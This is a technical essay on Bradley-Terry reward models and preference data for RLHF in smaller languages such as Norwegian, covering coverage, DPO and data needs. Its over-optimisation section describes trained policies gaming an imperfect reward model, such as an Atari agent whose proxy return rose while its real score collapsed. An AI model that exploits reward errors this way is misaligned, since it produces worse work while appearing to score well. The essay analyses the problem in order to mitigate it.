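# Bradley-Terry reward models and the need for preference data in the target language

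## What the comparisons must contain for the scores to be right

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people prefer, after the model has already learned from a large body of text (pretraining). It usually begins with a reward model, which gives a prompt x and an answer y a single number, r(x, y), that stands for how good the answer is. Developers fit it to a preference dataset: a collection of prompts, each with two answers and a label saying which one people preferred. The Bradley-Terry model connects the labels to the numbers. It makes the probability that people prefer answer y₁ to answer y₂ a logistic function of the difference in score,

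P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ),

and training minimises the average, over the dataset, of

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)),

where y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one. Scores enter this loss only as the difference between two answers to the same prompt. What the dataset has to contain follows almost entirely from that fact.

### No common scale across prompts or languages

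Take any function f of the prompt alone and replace r(x, y) with r(x, y) + f(x). The extra term appears in both scores and cancels. Suppose a model scores two answers to a tax question at 2 and 1, and two poems written to order at 5 and 4. Adding 10 to both poems leaves each gap at 1, each predicted preference at 73%, and the loss exactly where it was. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a training method discussed further on, treats two such reward functions as equivalent and proves that they give the same preference probabilities. It also proves that they lead to the same optimal policy, the policy being the language model that developers train to produce high-reward answers. (The proof assumes the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model.)

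The missing scale is harmless when the scores only rank answers to one prompt, but not when somebody compares scores between prompts, for instance by discarding every training example that scores below 3, or by averaging scores to show that an assistant is better in English than in Norwegian.

The same applies to languages. If both answers in every pair share a language, subtracting 3 from the score of every Norwegian answer leaves the score difference within each pair unchanged, so even a million comparisons in each language would not reveal the offset. A model could therefore fit the labels perfectly and still produce the score differences between languages that a later section reports. Only comparisons across languages, such as between an English reply and a Norwegian reply to the same Norwegian question, provide information about the offset.

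*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) considers the special case in which every answer has its own free score. The comparisons can then be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each answer and a line for each comparison. If the lines connect all the dots, the comparisons can determine the scores up to one overall constant. If the graph is in separate pieces, each piece has its own constant. When comparisons are only between answers to the same prompt, there is at least one piece per prompt.

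Real preference data are much sparser than that. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, point out that an answer typically appears in a single comparison, so N answers come with only N/2 comparisons. Estimating N separate scores from random pairs takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons. Public leaderboards that rank chatbots with the same Bradley-Terry model have far more data for each score. The one they cite had 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, so each chatbot appeared in over 26,000 on average. A reward model also has to score answers that nobody has compared with anything, which it can do only because it computes each score from features that many answers share.

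Features shared across prompts can appear to put scores for different prompts on a common scale. If a model learns from pairs that accuracy is worth one point, it will score an accurate tax answer one point above an otherwise similar inaccurate poem, although nobody compared the two. That one-point gap comes from the assumed formula. Pairs of responses to the same prompt also can't determine the weight of a feature such as "this prompt is in Norwegian", because both responses share it.

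Sun and colleagues suggest comparing answers to different prompts. In their experiments, with 40,000 simulated annotations, pairs drawn across prompts produced better reward models than pairs drawn within prompts, especially where the two answers to one prompt were of similar quality. The annotators were reward models, which can compare any two answers. The result therefore shows how useful such labels would be, but not whether a person can reliably judge that a good answer about tax is better than a decent poem.

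### Coverage: the model learns only where the answers differ

Suppose the reward is linear, r(x, y) = w·ψ(x, y), where ψ(x, y) is a list of d features and w is a list of d weights. This assumption is fairly realistic, because developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model and adding a final layer that outputs one number. The features are the activations just before that layer, and w holds that layer's weights.

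Let Δ = ψ(x, y⁺) − ψ(x, y⁻) be the difference between the two answers' features. The loss on a pair is then −log σ(w·Δ), which is logistic regression on differences. A gradient step on that pair moves w only along Δ. If no pair in the dataset differs along some direction, w keeps its initial component in that direction.

The matrix that records this is the covariance of the differences,

Σ = average over training pairs of ΔΔᵀ.

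For any direction v, vᵀΣv is the average of (v·Δ)², so it measures how much the paired answers differ along v. If it is zero, every value of w's component along v fits the data equally well. The usual coverage condition is that the smallest eigenvalue of Σ stays above some positive number ν, which rules out such directions.

The condition can be relaxed for features on which answers never differ. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two answers whose features are (1, 1) and (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), so the comparison gives no information about the first weight. That weight doesn't affect later choices as long as they are also between answers whose first feature is 1.

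Their main bound makes the dependence on data explicit. They assume that the true reward is linear in known, fixed features, that features and weights are bounded, that the weights sum to zero (to remove the arbitrary constant), and that labels really do follow the Bradley-Terry model. Let ŵ be the maximum-likelihood estimate and w₀ the truth. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

√(vᵀΣv) ≤ C·√((d + log(1/δ))/n), where v = ŵ − w₀

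and n is the number of pairs. (When Σ has flat directions that the assumptions do not rule out, the full version adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to Σ and a matching term on the right.)

The left-hand side is the root-mean-square error in predicted score differences, taken over the training pairs. Quadrupling the data halves the bound, and quadrupling the number of features roughly doubles it. The factor C also grows with the largest score the assumptions allow, by a factor of about 9.5 if scores can reach 2 in absolute value and about 150 if they can reach 5. It grows because when one answer is overwhelmingly better, the label is nearly certain in advance and gives little information about the size of the gap.

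An error that is small on the training pairs need not be small elsewhere. For a new pair whose features differ by u, the error in the predicted score difference is at most the training error multiplied by √(uᵀΣ⁻¹u). This multiplier, the coverage of the new pair, is modest if the training answers often differed in the way the new ones do, and it goes to infinity as u approaches a direction in which they never differed. Collecting more pairs of the same kind lowers the training error but does not change the multiplier. Zhu and colleagues conclude that someone choosing which pairs to label next should look for those with the largest multiplier.

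They also prove that poor coverage can make a policy perform badly even when the estimate converges. They construct a problem with four possible answers in which a policy that always takes the top-scoring answer loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, however many comparisons there are. A rarely compared answer can get a high score by chance, and the policy then picks it, which is one route to over-optimisation (discussed in the next section). A pessimistic version, which lowers each answer's score in proportion to the score's uncertainty, avoids this failure. Pessimism protects against wrong scores in a language with few comparisons, but it can't determine which of two answers in that language is better.

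### An example with accuracy and inflection

Suppose each answer has two features. The first is 1 if the answer is factually accurate and 0 if not. The second is 1 if a Norwegian answer inflects its words correctly ("et stort hus", a big house) and 0 if it does not ("en stor hus"). Every English answer gets 0 on the second feature.

The training set has 100 English pairs. In each of them one answer is accurate and the other isn't, so Δ is (1, 0) or (−1, 0), and people choose the accurate answer 75 times. The log-likelihood is

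75·log σ(a) + 25·log σ(−a),

where a is the weight on accuracy. It peaks where σ(a) = 0.75, that is, at a = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 = 1.10. The weight on inflection, call it m, does not occur in the formula. Σ has a 1 in its top-left corner and zeros everywhere else.

We now apply the fitted model to Norwegian answers. Each row below describes a reward model that fits the English data as well as any model can.

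| Inflection weight m | Log-likelihood of the 100 English pairs | Predicted preference for an accurate, badly inflected answer over an inaccurate, well inflected one | Predicted preference for good over bad inflection, both answers accurate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | −56.23 | 89% | 27% |
| 0 | −56.23 | 75% | 50% |
| 1.10 | −56.23 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | −56.23 | 29% | 88% |

Even the sign of m is undetermined. In practice, its value depends on where it starts. If m starts at zero, it stays there, and the reward model scores good and bad Norwegian the same. Training a policy against that model then doesn't reward correct inflection, so any tendency to inflect correctly has to come from pretraining.

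The accuracy weight a, by contrast, is fairly well determined. Each pair contributes information 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, so 100 pairs contribute 18.75, and the standard error is 1/√18.75, or about 0.23. An approximate 95% interval for a runs from 0.65 to 1.55, which corresponds to a preference for the accurate answer of between 66% and 83%. A million English pairs would reduce the standard error to about 0.002 but would still leave the likelihood flat in m. Twenty Norwegian pairs that differ only in inflection, with the same 75% preference, would give a crude estimate of m, with a standard error of about 0.52.

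Norwegian pairs alone can also fail to determine both weights. If a developer pairs the output of a strong model with that of a weak one, and the strong model is always both more accurate and better inflected, every Δ is (1, 1) or its negative. The data then determine only the sum a + m, so the likelihood is flat in one direction, as it is with English pairs alone. Adding English pairs separates the two weights, provided accuracy has the same weight in both languages, because the English pairs determine a and the Norwegian pairs determine the sum.

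### Why the standard error does not carry over to thousands of features

The 0.23 from just 100 comparisons holds only if there is one unknown weight and every pair is fully informative about it.

It also rests on a large-sample result. Zhu and colleagues show that, as n grows with the number of features fixed, √n times the estimation error approaches a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of the information matrix. Suppose there are instead 4,096 features and still 100 pairs. The 100 differences span at most 100 directions, so the likelihood is flat in at least 3,996 directions. Some setting of the weights will usually order all 100 pairs correctly, and then the likelihood has no finite peak, because scaling the weights up always improves the fit. Only regularisation or early stopping halts their growth. The ratio of features to pairs, d/n, was 1/100 for the single accuracy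 weight and is now about 41. Returning it to 1/100 would take about 410,000 pairs.

Weights are harder to estimate when features are correlated. For example, more accurate responses may also tend to be longer, which makes it harder to separate the effect of accuracy from that of length. If the differences in accuracy and length between the two responses in each comparison have a correlation of 0.9, the standard error of each weight is about 2.3 times larger than if they were uncorrelated.

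Reward modelling is easier in practice than this arithmetic suggests. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful prompts and answers usually lie near a surface of much lower dimension than d, so the effective number of unknowns may be far smaller than the number of activations. How much smaller has to be measured for each language. Developers also retrain the layers beneath the last one, which changes ψ, and the linear theory does not cover that.

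Sun and colleagues drop the linearity assumption and use a neural network on top of a fixed embedding (a list of d numbers representing the prompt and answer together). They prove that its predicted preference probabilities converge to the true ones if the true reward varies smoothly with the embedding, the true probabilities are not too often near 0 or 1, the network is sparse with bounded weights and a suitable size, and training comes close to the global minimum of the loss. The error shrinks roughly like n to the power −k/(k + d), where k is larger for smoother rewards. With k = 4 and four embedding dimensions, halving the error takes four times the data. With 100 dimensions, it takes about 67 million times the data, ignoring logarithmic factors. These are worst-case rates, so I read them as showing that guaranteed convergence doesn't ensure a small error with a realistic amount of data.

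They conclude that the estimate approaches the true reward up to an additive constant. The theorem averages its error over pairs drawn the way the training pairs were, so if those pairs all compare answers to the same prompt, the guarantee covers only reward differences within prompts. This is consistent with each prompt having its own free offset. For the same reason, the theorem gives no assurance about a region of the embedding space from which no pairs came. It supports using a model trained on English to score Norwegian answers only to the extent that the embedding places them among the English ones.

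### When the right order is enough

All of this concerns recovering the scores themselves, but Sun and colleagues argue that developers may need only the right order of answers. They call a reward model order-consistent if it always scores a truly better answer higher than a worse one. Any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward meets this definition. Only the order matters in one common use of reward models, which is to sample N answers and keep the one with the highest score.

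This weaker aim allows simpler training. The paper's alternative to Bradley-Terry is an ordinary classifier that takes one answer at a time and predicts whether people chose or rejected it. Its raw output is used as the score. In more than 12,000 runs with simulated annotators, the classifiers generally did better and were more robust to noisy labels, but Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong.

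The size of the gaps between scores can matter as well as their order. In the standard reinforcement-learning setup, the optimal policy weights each answer by its probability under the starting model times e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. If two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, a score gap of 1 gives the better answer 73% of their combined probability, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Two reward models can therefore both get the order right and still produce different policies. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) make a related point about risk. Choosing between a safe, mediocre action and one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic requires knowing how much better one outcome is than another. They grant that in deterministic tasks the optimal policy depends only on the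 order, but add that the strength of preferences also helps a model generalise. For example, if people strongly prefer A to C and only slightly prefer A to B, then B probably beats C, even if nobody compared them.

In the inflection example, ranking two accurate answers correctly requires only the sign of m. If the true preference is 75%, the majority in a sample of twenty Norwegian pairs would indicate the correct sign about 99 times in 100. The English pairs would provide no information about the sign. A developer who needs only the correct order therefore needs fewer comparisons in each direction, but still needs comparisons in all the same directions. Where accuracy and inflection conflict, even the order depends on which weight is larger, so the sign of m is not enough.

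### Direct preference optimisation needs the same pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without first training a reward model. These requirements still apply, because its loss is the same likelihood written in terms of the policy instead of the reward.

The derivation starts from the optimal policy just mentioned. Writing π for that policy and π₀ for the starting model,

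π(y given x) = π₀(y given x)·e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β·log(π(y given x)/π₀(y given x)) + β·log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also stresses, so it is one of the prompt shifts that cancel from the Bradley-Terry model. What remains is

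−log σ(β·log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − β·log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))),

averaged over exactly the same triples of prompt, preferred answer and rejected answer. The log-ratio acts as the reward, and *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) accordingly describes DPO as learning a reward function implicitly. Under mild assumptions, the original paper proves, this form can represent every reward function up to a prompt shift. The change of variables loses no reward functions and adds no information.

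The coverage requirement also applies to DPO. If the policy's log-probabilities are linear in ψ, up to normalisation, then the difference between the two log-probabilities in a pair is again a weight vector multiplied by Δ, and Σ has the same flat directions. Along a flat direction, a separately trained reward model keeps its initial weight, whereas DPO leaves the policy where π₀ was, so the English pairs in the example would neither improve nor damage the Norwegian inflection. In a real network, where languages share parameters, this is only approximately true. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep-learning theory, includes coverage gaps among the failure modes of preference optimisation in general.

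DPO is more demanding in one respect, because its loss has no term for a prompt without a labelled pair. Reinforcement learning against a reward model can use unlabelled Norwegian prompts, since the policy generates answers and the reward model scores them, accurately or not.

### Where the language of the pairs enters

These results require the differences between answers in the target domain (the prompts and answers on which the model will be used) to lie in directions that the training pairs cover, whatever language those pairs are in. Norwegian comparisons are the obvious way to meet this requirement for Norwegian. English comparisons would also meet it if the differences between their answers, as represented by the model's features, covered the directions in which Norwegian answers differ.

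Suppose the encoder has a single feature for "grammatical", which responds both to a wrong article in Norwegian and to a wrong verb ending in English. English pairs in which one answer is ungrammatical then have a non-zero second entry in Δ, and the weight learned from them applies directly to Norwegian. This fails if the encoder uses separate features for Norwegian inflection, or has none. It also fails if the feature is shared but the two answers in each English pair never differ in it, which seems quite likely where fluent models wrote both. In that second case, a better multilingual encoder would not help, but adding deliberately ungrammatical English answers might.

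*Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (Lin, Son and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory that doesn't rely on such sharing. It treats every language as a separate task and assumes the eigenvalue condition on Σ for each one. The method learns a starting point from other languages, then adapts it on as few as 100 pairs in the target language, with win rates up to 33.4% better than baseline methods. A hundred pairs cannot satisfy the eigenvalue condition by themselves when there are more than 100 features, so most of the adapted model's accuracy must come from the starting point. The gain is evidence that other languages supply a good deal of coverage, though the method still uses some comparisons from the target language.

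A developer can also check coverage before paying for any labels, because Σ depends on the answers' features and not on which answer people chose. The developer can generate pairs of Norwegian answers, compute uᵀΣ⁻¹u for each using the English Σ (adding a small multiple of the identity matrix if Σ has flat directions), and compare the results with the average over the English pairs, which is d when Σ is invertible. Much larger values mean that the English comparisons leave those Norwegian choices undetermined.

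Small values of u are necessary but not sufficient for trusting the scores. The features may miss a quality that Norwegian readers care about, in which case u does not reflect it. The calculation also assumes one set of weights for everybody, which can be wrong when annotators are pooled or preferences are cyclic. The exact requirement is that the comparisons provide coverage in the model's own features. Whether comparisons in another language do this has to be tested, and the answer may differ between encoders, datasets and language pairs.

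## The case for collecting human preferences in the target language

The argument for collecting comparisons in Norwegian rests on two claims about training and doesn't require Norwegians to have unusual tastes. The first claim is that a reward model is most accurate on prompts and answers like those it was trained on. The second is that optimisation drives the policy towards answers unlike those. A reward model trained on English comparisons may already be inaccurate on Norwegian text, and training can then move the policy's answers even further from anything the annotators saw. If both claims hold, the scores will continue to reflect quality only while people who read Norwegian keep comparing the answers that the Norwegian policy produces.

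### Over-optimisation

Over-optimisation is a fall in true quality when training pushes a policy too far towards an imperfect reward. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) describes an early demonstration in Atari games. Researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The agent's return according to the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed.

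Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of annotators. They treated this "gold" model's scores as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of those pairs, optimised a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

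They measured how far each policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting policy, which is zero when the two give every answer the same probability. Writing d for the square root of that divergence, they found that the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

for best-of-n sampling (keeping whichever of n answers the proxy scores highest), and

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

for reinforcement learning. Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly the gain turns into a loss. Take invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 in the first formula. The true score peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to keeping the best of about 1,400 answers, and is back to its starting value at d = 5. Past that point the policy is worse than the one the developer began with. The best-of-n formula also passed a proper test: the researchers chose it from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

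Gao and colleagues attribute the β term mostly to answers that lie outside the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training pairs, the proxy learns to reward length, and the policy keeps lengthening its answers after length stops helping. In their experiments, a penalty for drifting from the starting policy stopped the policy earlier on the same curve but did not fix the problem. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

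Skipping the reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the curve used for reinforcement learning to results from methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of true quality. The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the square root of that divergence, did about as well.

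None of these experiments varied the language. They show that a policy can exploit a proxy's errors even when the proxy was trained on the same kind of prompts that the policy receives. A proxy trained on data in another language has those errors plus any that come from the change of language.

### How much additional comparisons help

Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same data four times didn't change the gold score, but using four times as much data improved it substantially. Larger reward models needed nearly as much data as smaller ones to pass the threshold, though the researchers say this contradicts other internal results and may be peculiar to their set-up.

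They found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, every possible answer has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence, the expected gain over the starting policy is at most

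s·√(2·min(K, log(1 + 2pM))).

The second term in the minimum comes from counting the answers that were compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt, and the developer knows nothing about the rest. The best of N normal draws lies only about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, so the benefit grows extremely slowly as comparisons are added. With p = 1 and K large enough not to be the limit, the ceiling is 4.1 standard deviations for 2,000 comparisons and 5.1 for 200,000. The formula also implies that a developer with few comparisons should stop optimising sooner, with K around log(pM).

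They tested the prediction with labels from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in peak gold score, compared with 99.0% for a line in log M and 57.1% for a line in M. Those runs can't distinguish the two logarithmic forms, but they rule out anything close to proportional returns.

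This result supports collecting a modest number of comparisons in the target language and weakens the case for collecting hundreds of thousands. However, Aouad and colleagues located each peak using the gold score, which a real developer doesn't have. They also enlarged the dataset by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, so their smallest set covered only two prompts, and 600 comparisons spread over 600 prompts might give quite different results. The theory also can't show whether English data helps Norwegian, because it treats the rewards of different answers as independent and so excludes the shared features that any transfer between languages would rely on.

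### Why developers collect comparisons again

One remedy for over-optimisation is to pause, have people compare answers from the current policy, and train a new reward model on those comparisons. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose k rounds of training each cover a distance d/k. Each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), so together they add

d(α − β log d + β log k).

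With k rounds, the developer gains βd log k over one long round, or 1.39βd for four rounds. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add across rounds. It can't hold for arbitrarily many rounds, and fresh comparisons don't reduce the errors already included in α, such as ordinary noise in the proxy.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, dealt with the same drift in a different kind of training. They trained a language model to critique two answers and then choose between them, while a second model scored the critiques. The critiques changed during training, which made the second model less accurate, so they updated it continuously. The updates took no new human work because people had already written critiques of some of the answer pairs, and another language model measured how closely each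 new critique matched the human one. The results were comparable to using human critiques throughout.

That shortcut depends on having a human text to compare with. A preference label does not provide one, because it only compares two earlier answers, and the policy now writes different ones. A developer who follows the iterative recipe in a smaller language therefore needs annotators who remain available between rounds, because a one-off dataset will go out of date as the policy improves.

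### Accuracy outside the training domain

Over-optimisation experiments show what happens to the policy. Other studies directly measure the reward model's pairwise accuracy, which is the share of labelled pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary reward models with the implicit reward in a DPO-trained policy, using only English data. In one experiment they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with labels from the same annotators. In another they kept the prompts but took the test answers from a different model. They also trained on one general preference dataset and tested on five others. Both kinds of reward lost accuracy on unfamiliar datasets, but DPO lost more. The ordinary reward model was more accurate in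 52% of comparisons on familiar data and in over 90% on unfamiliar data. They put DPO's loss of accuracy at 3% on average and 7% at worst.

These differences affected the final policy. The researchers took a small model with a 5.9% win rate against GPT-4 on a standard test of instruction following and trained it in rounds on its own answers to new prompts. After two rounds, the win rate was 13.9% when an ordinary reward model labelled the answers and 11.1% when the DPO reward did. A mismatch between the training pairs and their eventual use is therefore a greater risk for a developer who relies on DPO.

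In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested how language alone affects an English reward model. They started with human-labelled English summaries and machine-translated the source texts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German.

| Prompt | Answers | Pairwise accuracy | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
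| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing when everything was translated. Its calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, also rose when the answers were in another language. Translating the answers hurt the model much more than translating the prompts. In a comparison test, randomly inserting, deleting or replacing 15% of the words in the English texts had roughly the same effect as changing the language.

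Bad translation may cause part of the loss, since it can change which summary is better while the label stays the same. The reward model is also small and old by current standards. All three languages are close relatives of English with plenty of text on the web, so the result could understate the loss for a language with less text.

Larger and more recent results complicate the idea that training data should simply match the domain. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) present a human-labelled dataset from NVIDIA and train separate reward models on its parts. The table gives the models' accuracy on three categories of RM-Bench, an English benchmark in which the worse answer typically contains a planted error.

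| Training comparisons | Chat | Mathematics | Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General conversation only | 71.9% | 79.8% | 63.1% |
| Science and mathematics only | 70.9% | 79.9% | 68.5% |
| Code only | 67.3% | 71.4% | 65.5% |
| All three | 75.4% | 84.5% | 69.3% |

Adding the specialist data to the general data improved accuracy in every category, although it also enlarged the dataset. But the model trained only on code was worse at judging code than the model trained on science and mathematics, which used little more than half as many comparisons. Wang, Zeng and colleagues suggest that the code data measured a somewhat different quality from the benchmark, because their instructions asked annotators to consider comments and coding style, while the benchmark scores only correctness.

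### Which human comparisons exist

This discussion assumes that most languages lack preference data. The next table covers four widely used general-purpose datasets with human labels. Anthropic's HH-RLHF was among the first. Volunteers around the world created OpenAssistant, described in *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf et al., 2023). NVIDIA produced the other two.

| Dataset | Released | Size | Languages | Share in English | Annotators |
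| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF | April 2022 | About 170,000 comparisons | English | All | Crowd-workers |
| OpenAssistant | April 2023 | 161,443 messages with 461,292 quality ratings | 35 | Under half of messages | Over 13,500 volunteers |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | October 2024 | 9,125 comparisons | English | All | Three to five per comparison |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | March 2025 | 40,476 comparisons | 14 | 80% | Over 6,400, from 77 countries or regions |

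English and Spanish account for roughly 70% of OpenAssistant's messages, and Norwegian for well under 1%. HelpSteer3-Preference has no Norwegian. Of its 8,063 comparisons in languages other than English, 30.2% (about 2,400) are in Chinese and 10.4% are in Korean, while Polish and Indonesian have fewer than 200 each. If Gao and colleagues' threshold of 2,000 applied to each language separately, only Chinese would pass it.

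The leaderboard LMArena, which supplied the prompts for Aouad and colleagues, has also released a collection of about 140,000 votes. Its visitors write in whatever language they like, so the amount of data for any one language depends on who visits. These general-purpose collections now contain some data for widely spoken languages, though not much, and still little or none for languages such as Norwegian.

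Developers can also get more comparisons in the target language by translating English ones and keeping the labels, as LeVine and colleagues did for their test. Each label then records someone's judgment of the English text. A translation system may fix a grammatical mistake that made one answer worse, or introduce a mistake into the better one. It also leaves unnatural phrasing, called translationese, in both answers. If the same system translated both, they may hardly differ in how natural they sound. The pair then gives no information about how much naturalness should count, so the coverage problem remains even though the data are in the target language.

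HelpSteer3-Preference avoids this problem. Its multilingual prompts came from conversations that users had shared, and language models answered them directly in the target language. People fluent in that language then compared the answers. The answers are still machine-written, so if every available model writes poor Norwegian, no pair will contain an example of good Norwegian to prefer.

### How HelpSteer3-Preference checked its multilingual labels

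NVIDIA hired the translation company Translated to find and manage the multilingual annotators, and Scale AI for the English part. Translated's annotators had to be fluent in the language they were judging. Three to five of them independently compared each pair of answers on a six-point scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, and gave a reason in 10 to 50 words of English. They could search the web for facts but could not use language models. Under the guidelines, they had to penalise answers in the wrong language.

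The researchers then discarded any pair that at least one annotator had marked as having no valid answer. For each remaining pair, they kept the three judgements that agreed best, and removed the pair if those three were more than two points apart. Agreement, measured by a weighted kappa (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.857 in the multilingual part and between 0.894 and 0.897 in the English parts. These figures exclude the outliers, so they overstate how closely two randomly chosen annotators would agree.

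Wang, Zeng and colleagues do not give a total cost, though they report that Translated's active annotators earn at least the local minimum wage. The amount of labour is easier to estimate. At three to five judgements each, the multilingual pairs that were kept took between 24,000 and 40,000 judgements. Annotators also rated each answer on five scales and explained their overall rating in 50 to 250 words. Assuming ten minutes per judgement, the total would be 4,000 to 6,700 hours. At that rate, three people judging each of 2,000 Norwegian pairs would need 1,000 hours in total. A company or a national research programme could pay for that, but it is a lot to ask of volunteers, and each later round of collection would require more hours.

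The resulting reward models did well, but their scores support the case for target-language data only indirectly, because the two benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench, are in English. On RM-Bench, a 70-billion-parameter model trained only on the multilingual part, which covers 13 other languages, scored 82.4%, while a model trained on the much larger English part scored 79.9%. On JudgeBench, the English model did better, scoring 73.7% to the multilingual model's 69.4%.

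Much of the difference on RM-Bench comes from length. When both answers were short, the two models chose the correct one about equally often (84.6% for the English model and 84.7% for the multilingual one). When the wrong answer was longer, the English model fell to 59.8% and the multilingual one only to 78.3%. The two groups of annotators worked for different companies and judged different prompts, and those at Translated gave more hedged verdicts. Any of these differences could explain the result, so it doesn't show that the languages themselves made the difference.

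The multilingual reward model's better score on RM-Bench did not lead to a better policy either. NVIDIA trained the same starting model against each reward model and tested it on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user requests. The starting model scored 62.4. Training with the multilingual reward model raised this to 69.8, and with the English one to 87.0.

All of these tests are in English, so they do not show whether the multilingual reward model judges Korean or Polish better than the English one does. The argument for target-language data depends on that question. A fair test would use the same annotation budget and guidelines for each source of preference data, and measure accuracy on new pairs in the target language.

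### Small, noisy or narrow data

One objection to collecting preferences in the target language is that a dataset can be in the right language and still be bad. Wang, Zeng and colleagues, for example, criticise OpenAssistant for the limited quality control of its volunteers' work and the simplicity of its prompts, and they make no exception for its rarer languages.

The objection that the dataset would be small is probably the easiest of these to answer. Gao and colleagues' threshold applies to reward models that learn preferences from one dataset alone, but a developer can adapt a reward model trained on other languages, as the meta-learning method in the previous section did with as few as 100 pairs. The slow growth that Aouad and colleagues found also supports collecting even a small dataset, because it makes the early comparisons the most valuable. The argument for collecting some Norwegian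 data is therefore stronger than the argument for training on Norwegian data alone.

Developers can mostly make up for random labelling errors by collecting more comparisons. If annotators pick the wrong answer at random in a fifth of cases, a developer needs roughly 2.8 times as many comparisons to detect a slight preference with the same confidence. In their noisy experiments, Aouad and colleagues drew the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them, and the peak score still grew roughly with √log M. But if annotators consistently favour long answers, or mistake confident writing for accurate writing, more labels from the same people will reproduce the bias more precisely. This risk is greater in a small language with few qualified annotators, because the habits of a handful of people can shape the whole dataset.

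Narrow coverage is harder to fix by adding data of the same kind. All the coding requests in HelpSteer3-Preference are in English. Its annotators also had instructions to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so even a Norwegian version would contain no comparisons of personal tax advice. The results for Reddit and news summaries suggest that such gaps matter within a single language. A developer with money for 2,000 Norwegian comparisons would do better to spread them over the subjects users will ask about than to label casual conversations because those are the easiest to find. Favouring pairs that differ in ways the existing data don't cover would also help.

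## The case for reusing a reward model trained in another language

A developer with no Norwegian comparisons could use a reward model trained on English comparisons to score Norwegian answers. This is an example of cross-lingual transfer, which means training a model on labelled data in one language and using it in another. Reusing the model costs almost nothing, and one reward model can score answers in many languages.

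Reusing an English reward model for Norwegian works if two assumptions hold. First, the qualities people prefer in English answers must also matter in Norwegian ones. Second, the reward model must be able to detect those qualities in Norwegian text. It can't learn Norwegian from English comparisons, so the language model it is built on must have been pretrained on enough Norwegian.

### Summaries and dialogue in well-resourced languages

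Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks in *Reuse Your Rewards*. For summarisation, they used Seahorse, a dataset of human-rated summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese. They trained one reward model per language on 7,679 to 14,031 ratings, starting from a multilingual model with 3.7 billion parameters. Each rating marks a single summary as good or bad, so these reward models are classifiers, not Bradley-Terry models. For dialogue, they trained Bradley-Terry models on the English, Spanish and Russian comparisons in OpenAssistant.

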